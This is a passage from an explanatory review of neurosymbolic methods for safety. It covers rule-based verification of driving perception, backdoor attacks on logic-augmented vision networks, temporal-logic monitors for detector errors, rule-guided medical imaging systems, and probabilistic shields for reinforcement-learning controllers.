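With scores of 0.7 for brake, 0.3 for accelerate, 0.6 for red_light and 0.8 for car_in_front, P is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 0.72.

The circuit contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so Manginas and colleagues attach it to the networks like extra layers and run existing verification software on the whole system. The software starts from a range of values for every pixel and computes a range for each later number. Suppose it finds 0.6 to 0.9 for brake, 0.1 to 0.4 for accelerate, 0.3 to 0.4 for red_light and 0 to 0.1 for car_in_front. The lowest possible P is then 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.65, which is above 0.5, so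 the software certifies the image.

That figure is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest score for brake with the lowest for accelerate, although the two scores always add up to 1. The true minimum for these ranges is about 0.82. This pessimism can stop the software from certifying a safe image, but it never causes it to certify an unsafe one.

The test used 3,143 frames from the ROAD-R road videos, at 240 × 320 pixels, and two six-layer networks that were right about 97% of the time. Manginas and colleagues kept only frames whose labels obeyed both rules, and ran the verification on the fifth of them held back from training. It took about 0.09 seconds per image:

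| Largest change to any pixel | Images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Even the largest change tested is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, it is a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image, which is about 0.004. Rain or glare changes an image far more. The 0% means only that the method could not rule out that such a small change would fool the networks. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained to be easy to verify would allow much larger changes.

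Exact verification is impractical. The most extreme values of P occur where each network output is at one end of its range, so an exact method may have to check 2ⁿ combinations for n outputs. On a task that adds several handwritten digits, a solver that handled the logic exactly could not verify a single five-digit example within 72 hours at the largest change tested. At a smaller change, where both methods finished, the approximate method certified almost as many examples as the exact solver (76.7% versus 78.3%).

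Even a certified image can lead to a crash, because the certificate covers only agreement with the rules. If the detector gives a real red light a score of 0.01 and the other network gives accelerating a score of 0.99, the rules hold with probability of about 0.99, and the car drives through the light.

### When somebody tampers with the training data

In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate errors, unlike the accidental ones discussed so far. They trained DeepProbLog and matching plain networks on data containing tampered examples, so that a hidden signal in an image would trigger the attacker's chosen answer. The systems behaved normally on ordinary images. Both designs used the same image network, so any difference between them came from the logic.

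One task was SDD-OIA, in which a system reads 21 concepts from a driving scene and derives the allowed actions. The table shows how often the attacker got the chosen answer, as a range over four kinds of attack:

| Attacker's chosen answer | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 51–98% | 59–97% |
| Stop | 52–98% | 48–98% |
| No action at all | 53–100% | 47–99% |
| Forward and stop together | 42–100% | 0% |

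The rules forbid driving forward and stopping at the same time, so DeepProbLog gives that combination a probability of zero whatever the image network outputs. An attacker can still make the network output concepts that permit driving forward, such as a clear road, and the logic then validly derives "forward". In three of the four kinds of attack, this worked more than 90% of the time.

The third row is a case of a missing rule. Like the contradictory answer, "no action at all" never occurs in the untampered data, but the rules do not exclude it. A rule requiring at least one action would have blocked it too.

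Corallo and colleagues also used tasks in which the attacker controls only part of the input. In one, the system reads a digit from an image and multiplies it by a known number from 0 to 9. The attacker can't change that number. If the hidden signal always makes the network read the same digit z, the attacker's best possible success rate for an answer y is

R(y) = the largest share of known numbers c, over all digits z, for which z × c = y

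For y = 0, making the network read a 0 works whatever the other digit c is, so R, the share of cases in which the attack can succeed, is 100%. For y = 24, reading a 6 works only when c is 4, so R is about 10%. No two digits multiply to 13, so R is zero. Against DeepProbLog, the three kinds of attack that worked on this task succeeded 91–100% of the time for 0, at most 10% for 24 and never for 13. Plain networks gave the answer 13 in 60–89% of cases. Designers can calculate R before training to find out which wrong answers their rules still allow.

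The logic offered little protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. On the driving task, the strongest attack of this kind succeeded 96% of the time against DeepProbLog and 95% against the plain network. Like the plain network, the image network inside DeepProbLog had learned the hidden signal, and the rules only limited its effect. Corallo and colleagues did not test an attacker who can also tamper with concept labels, but expect that such an attacker might get past the reasoning layer.

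The results for logic look better on traffic signs. A survey by Manas and colleagues describes a system that learns rules about the shapes and colours of signs and adds them to the training loss as a soft constraint. On a German collection of traffic signs, it did significantly better than ordinary networks when the test images were deliberately altered, and about as well on normal images. The survey does not give the size of the gain.

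The two results are compatible. In the traffic-sign test, the attack came after training on clean data, and the rules let the network check several properties against each other. A small alteration that makes a stop sign look like a speed-limit sign would also have to hide its octagonal shape and red colour. In SDD-OIA, the attacker could shift all 21 concepts together because they came from the same tampered network.

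### Can logic detect a detector's mistakes?

A rule can expose a mistake if it makes the detector's output contradict itself. The ROAD-R rules check each frame separately. Rules that compare frames can find other contradictions, because real objects do not vanish for an instant or turn into something else. Temporal logic can express such rules. One example is that an object seen for five frames does not vanish for one:

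seen(x, t−5) ∧ … ∧ seen(x, t−1) ∧ seen(x, t+1) ⇒ seen(x, t)

Here t is the frame number. The condition on frame t+1 excludes objects that have left the scene for good, so a program that checks the rule while driving can respond only one frame late. The tracker must also give the object the same identity in frame t+1 as it had before the gap, or the rule never applies.

In 2018, Dokhanchi and colleagues developed a temporal logic for statements about the objects a detector finds in video, but it could not express spatial relations, such as one object hiding another. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) added these relations. This makes it possible to check, for example, that a car's boxes in successive frames overlap by at least 10% and that every 3D box contains at least one laser measurement. These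 checks do not require labeled video.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran their rules on recorded data. On a KITTI driving video, one rule flagged a detector that labelled someone a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the next. The rules also found inconsistencies in the labels of public driving datasets, so they caught people's mistakes as well as detectors'. The full logic can be very slow to check, but a restricted version is fast enough to be practical. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks such rules while a detector is running, and connects it to the CARLA driving simulator.

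False alarms are the main practical difficulty. If a detector running at 25 frames per second misses a visible object in 5% of frames, independently, the five-frame rule would raise an alarm almost once a second for every object on the road. Each alarm would correspond to a real miss, but hardly any would matter for driving.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing rules, for example by requiring the right label in only four of every five frames. With the same 5% error rate, a rule that requires all five would fail in 23% of five-frame stretches, and the relaxed rule in about 2%. But the relaxed rule also ignores isolated errors that might matter. A cyclist who passes behind a bus would trigger a different kind of false alarm, unless the rule makes an exception for hidden objects.

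Consistent errors pass all of these checks. If a detector labels a pedestrian as a signpost in every frame, or never finds the pedestrian at all, its output contains no contradiction. Manas and colleagues describe a partial remedy, a system that uses a knowledge graph of driving scenes to guess which objects the detector missed. On real driving data, its first guess was right 87% of the time. Such a guess could justify slowing down, but it is not evidence that somebody is there.

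A temporal check could have given warning of the Tempe crash. Hekmatnejad and colleagues, who cite the crash as a reason for their work, propose a rule that an object must get a label within one second of its first detection and then keep it. The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and changed her label from "other" to "vehicle" 1.4 seconds later. A program that checked this rule, and recognised her as the same object throughout, would have raised an alarm at least 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres away, nearly twice the distance it needed to stop within its braking limits. But the same check would probably have gone off for many harmless objects on every test drive, and Uber had already added a pause before emergency braking because it feared false alarms.

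## What has been shown in medicine and robotics?

In medicine, hybrids have matched or beaten plain image networks in several studies, often with the largest lead on images from hospitals or collections not used in training. There is much less evidence from robotics. The best-documented tests of rules that block a robot's unsafe actions ran in video games and a simulated city, not on robots.

Many medical guidelines are easier to turn into rules than traffic law because they give measurements in centimetres. Traffic law often doesn't specify exact numbers. German law, for example, requires a "sufficient" following distance.

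### Staging lung cancer by written rules

Doctors sort lung tumours into four stages by size and extent. In simplified form, the international guidelines say:

- T1: at most 3 cm across and surrounded by lung tissue
- T2: more than 3 cm and up to 5 cm
- T3: more than 5 cm and up to 7 cm
- T4: more than 7 cm, or any size if the tumour has grown into a critical structure such as the diaphragm or the mediastinum (the space between the lungs, which contains the heart)

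*AnatomicalNets* (Chowdhury, Sarmun and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to CT scans. A detector finds the tumour on each slice, and three networks outline the tumour, the lungs and the mediastinum. A program then measures the tumour's largest dimension and its distance from surrounding structures, and fixed rules turn the measurements into a stage. Few images have the diaphragm marked, so the program estimates its position from the lowest tenth of the lungs.

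The pipeline gave the right stage for 201 of 220 patients (91.4%). Chowdhury and colleagues report that it did better than standard classifiers that go straight from scan to stage. The networks that draw the outlines had trained on other collections, but the tumour detector had trained on the collection that the test scans came from. No patients from other hospitals took part.

The weakest step is probably the test for invasion. The program treats a distance of zero between two outlines as invasion, but a tumour that merely touches the mediastinum also has a distance of zero. This may be why T4 had the lowest precision of the four stages, at 88%. Chowdhury and colleagues write that they take the maximum distance between the outlines, but that would almost never be zero, so they presumably mean the minimum.

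A radiologist can check such a result quickly because the pipeline shows the outline and measurement behind each stage. If the program measures 3.1 cm and the radiologist measures 2.9 cm, the disagreement is about the length, not the rule.

### When the images come from another hospital

Some epilepsy patients need surgery on the part of the brain where their seizures start. One way to find it is a scan that records brain activity while the patient rests. Software splits the recording into more than 110 components, of which only about five come from the seizure area, and an expert has to look through them all.

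In *XAI-MeD*, Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) combined a network that separates noise from real activity with a classifier built on expert knowledge. The classifier uses only four measurements that specialists consider informative, such as the number of active clusters and whether the activity runs through the brain's fluid-filled spaces. The combined system found 89.7% of the seizure components and left 18 for the expert to review, while a baseline built on expert knowledge alone found 79.5% and left 43. The network alone found 48.9%, but it was a weak baseline because it had been trained only to recognise noise.

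The system was trained on patients at a children's hospital in Phoenix, where its accuracy was 84.6%. Without retraining, it reached 87.5% on patients from the University of North Carolina. The network was worse at recognising noise in the new scans (70%, down from 80%), but the knowledge-based classifier made up for it.

They also tested the approach on diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, which doctors grade from 0 to 4. Here a detector finds bleeding and fatty deposits in photographs of the eye. Ten classifiers, one neural and one knowledge-based for each grade, then form a decision tree. Urooj and colleagues trained the system on three public collections at a time and tested it on the fourth:

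| Collection left out of training | Network alone | Knowledge alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 50.1% | 60.7% | 53.1% |
| EyePACS | 69.4% | 68.5% | 74.8% |
| Messidor | 58.1% | 58.7% | 68.3% |
| Messidor-2 | 67.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% |

The combined system averaged 68.0%, against 61.2% for the network alone and 65.5% for the best rival method. It helped most with the two most severe grades, which are rare, raising their F1 scores from 45.2 to 56.0 and from 51.8 to 62.4. On APTOS, though, the knowledge-based part did much better alone than in combination, so the decision tree does not always rely on the more accurate part.

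The rules in this system are looser than those for lung tumours. The system scores how fully each condition is met and adds up the scores using weights learned in training, so it can give a grade that contradicts the guidelines.

### Learning the rules from labelled images

*Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that learns its own rules for telling malignant skin conditions from benign ones. The network first detects which of 48 concepts, such as "ulcer" or "crust", an image shows. Dermatologists labelled these concepts in the training images. The next layers combine the concepts with "and" and "or", and every combination that applies adds its learned weight for or against a diagnosis. In the learned rules, ulcers, crusts and visible small blood vessels point to malignancy,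 which agrees with clinical knowledge.

The system converts each concept's score to yes or no before applying the rules. In the street scene, that kind of conversion discarded two useful warnings. Here it has an advantage because the later layers are learned. A score of 0.62 for "ulcer" can carry information about the image unrelated to ulcers, and learned layers will use that information if it helps in training, even though it may be useless on images from another clinic. Researchers call this concept leakage. A handwritten rule can't exploit the extra information, so the full score is usually the better input for such a rule.

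The test used one collection for training and another, unseen one to check whether the system still worked:

| System | Accuracy, same collection | Accuracy, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts with learned rules | 76.0% | 73.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts without rules | 73.5% | 63.8% |
| Best rival | 76.5% | 64.3% |

The rules raised accuracy by about 2 points on familiar images and by nearly 10 on unfamiliar ones. The version without rules also recognised the concepts less accurately, so the rules may not account for the whole gain. On the unfamiliar images the lead in F1 was smaller, 63.4 against 59.7 for the closest rival, which suggests that some of the extra accuracy came from the more common diagnosis. The model recognised the concepts with an F1 of only about 52, so it will sometimes apply a rule about ulcers to something else. On blood cells, where every method scored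 above 98%, the model with rules scored slightly below the best rival.

Readable concepts also let a doctor correct a mistake and see the diagnosis change. In tests of *NeRD* (2026), another rule-based system for skin images, such corrections took fewer edits and improved the diagnosis more. In a blind evaluation, experts found its explanations clinically plausible.

### Rules that only train or only explain

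Some medical systems use rules without guaranteeing that the final output follows them. *CPKD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to recognise the stages of an endoscopic operation that removes early tumours of the digestive tract. Rules in temporal logic state the order of the operation's seven standard steps, for example that marking the tumour comes before injecting fluid under it. A penalty during training discourages sequences that break these rules. The system matched or beat the best existing methods on two video collections and on videos from other centres. Because the penalty only discourages violations, the network can still predict an injection before any marking.

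*Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system that applies its rules only after the network has made a diagnosis. One rule uses the heart's share of the chest area as evidence of an enlarged heart, and a template then turns such evidence into a sentence for the doctor. The network's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, was 0.91 on data from the US National Institutes of Health and 0.85 on an outside collection. The rules cannot have contributed to either figure. They make the output easier to read, but a fluent explanation might also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

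### Shields: rules for a robot's next action

A shield is a logical component that keeps a learned controller from taking unsafe actions. It usually works while the controller is still learning by trial and error, whereas the guard on driving commands corrects a finished command. Older shields reject any action that a rule forbids, so they require certainty about whether there is an obstacle.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replaced the yes-or-no check with a probability. Suppose a robot can move forward, turn left or stop, and a detector reports a 0.3 probability of an obstacle ahead. In ProbLog, where `\+` means "not", the safety rule is:

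```
0.3 :: obstacle(front).
unsafe :- action(forward), obstacle(front).
safe :- \+ unsafe.
```

The shield multiplies the controller's probability for each action by the chance that the action is safe, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

| Action | Controller's probability | Chance it is safe | Product | After the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
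| Left | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Stop | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The products add up to 0.82, so the new probability of "forward" is 0.42 / 0.82, or 0.51. This lowers the chance of driving into an obstacle from 18% to about 15%. A rejecting shield with a threshold of 0.5 would treat the path as clear and leave "forward" at 0.6.

Yang and colleagues prove that this never makes the controller less safe, judged by the program's own probabilities, but it may not make the controller much safer. If the controller gives "forward" 0.99 and "stop" 0.01, and the obstacle has a probability of 0.9, "forward" still has a probability of 0.91 afterward. Only an action that is certainly unsafe gets a probability of zero.

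Training therefore also uses the semantic loss, applied here to the rule that the shielded action must be safe. This loss is 0.17 in the first example and 1.70 in the second, so training corrects the overconfident controller much more strongly. The program computes the safety of every available action, so the controller can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

The tests used three simple video games, including a car race in which the rule was to stay off the grass. Neural networks supplied the sensor readings with more than 99% accuracy. Over all of training, the shielded controller broke the rules 51.3% less often than one without a shield and 24.5% less often than one with a rejecting shield, and it scored slightly higher than both. In the car race, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors showed where the grass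 was but not the car's momentum.

### Looking further ahead

A car can be safe now and still be going too fast to stop. The obvious remedy is to write the next few steps into the logic program, but its cost grows very quickly:

| Steps ahead | Sensors needed | Size of the circuit | Time to evaluate | Violations (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
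| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | – |

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, keep the one-step program and let a neural network learn the rest. The controller chooses whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, and the network estimates the chance that a manoeuvre stays safe to the end. After each step, its estimate moves towards

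chance the current step is safe × estimated chance that the rest is safe

If the current step has a safety value of 0.9 and the rest have a combined value of 0.5, the target is their product, 0.45. The shield then reweights manoeuvres the same way it reweights single actions.

They tested this in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. On one map, pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours, and at each step there was a 30% chance that the car would repeat its last move whatever the controller chose. The new shield led to 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when the network learned along the way, and 98% fewer when it had learned beforehand from recorded manoeuvres. The 98% reduction would be hard to reproduce with a real robot, because recording manoeuvres before anyone knows which are safe may cause accidents.

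On a larger map, where the safe route was a long detour, the one-step shield produced few violations but its controller never learned to reach the goal. The new shield also produced few violations, and its controller did learn to reach the goal. But Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. Their controller received its position as coordinates instead of interpreting images, so this test resembles a real robot's perception less than the 2023 games do.

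Shindo and colleagues' rule-based agent, which learned its own version of "left of", has also played only Atari games. When enemies were included, it sometimes had to choose between a higher score and finishing the level.

### How far each field is from use

The medical systems used stored images from real patients. Testing on stored images from a second hospital or collection is already more than much of the field attempts. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* counted 213 studies, of which only 40 tested a model on outside data. Most of those 40 used another public benchmark, and tests on clinical data from several hospitals were rare. The next step for the medical hybrids would be a trial in which doctors use them on new patients.

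The next step for shields is a more realistic simulator, and Ascari and colleagues suggest CARLA. A physical robot would come after that. Yang and colleagues' shield handles only a short list of separate actions, whereas a robot arm or steering wheel moves continuously.

Medical rules can express sizes, contact between organs, the order of steps and combinations of findings, as long as each can be detected. The staging guidelines also count growth into the oesophagus, the spine or the point where the windpipe divides, but the lung pipeline has no network for detecting any of these. Urooj and colleagues add that a fixed set of rules misses rare cases, and that their lesion detectors need hand-labelled images, which many clinics lack.

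The shields' rules are much cruder. In LogiCity, the program checks the four neighbouring squares and always treats stopping as safe, so a robot that stopped in the path of a forklift would satisfy the rule.
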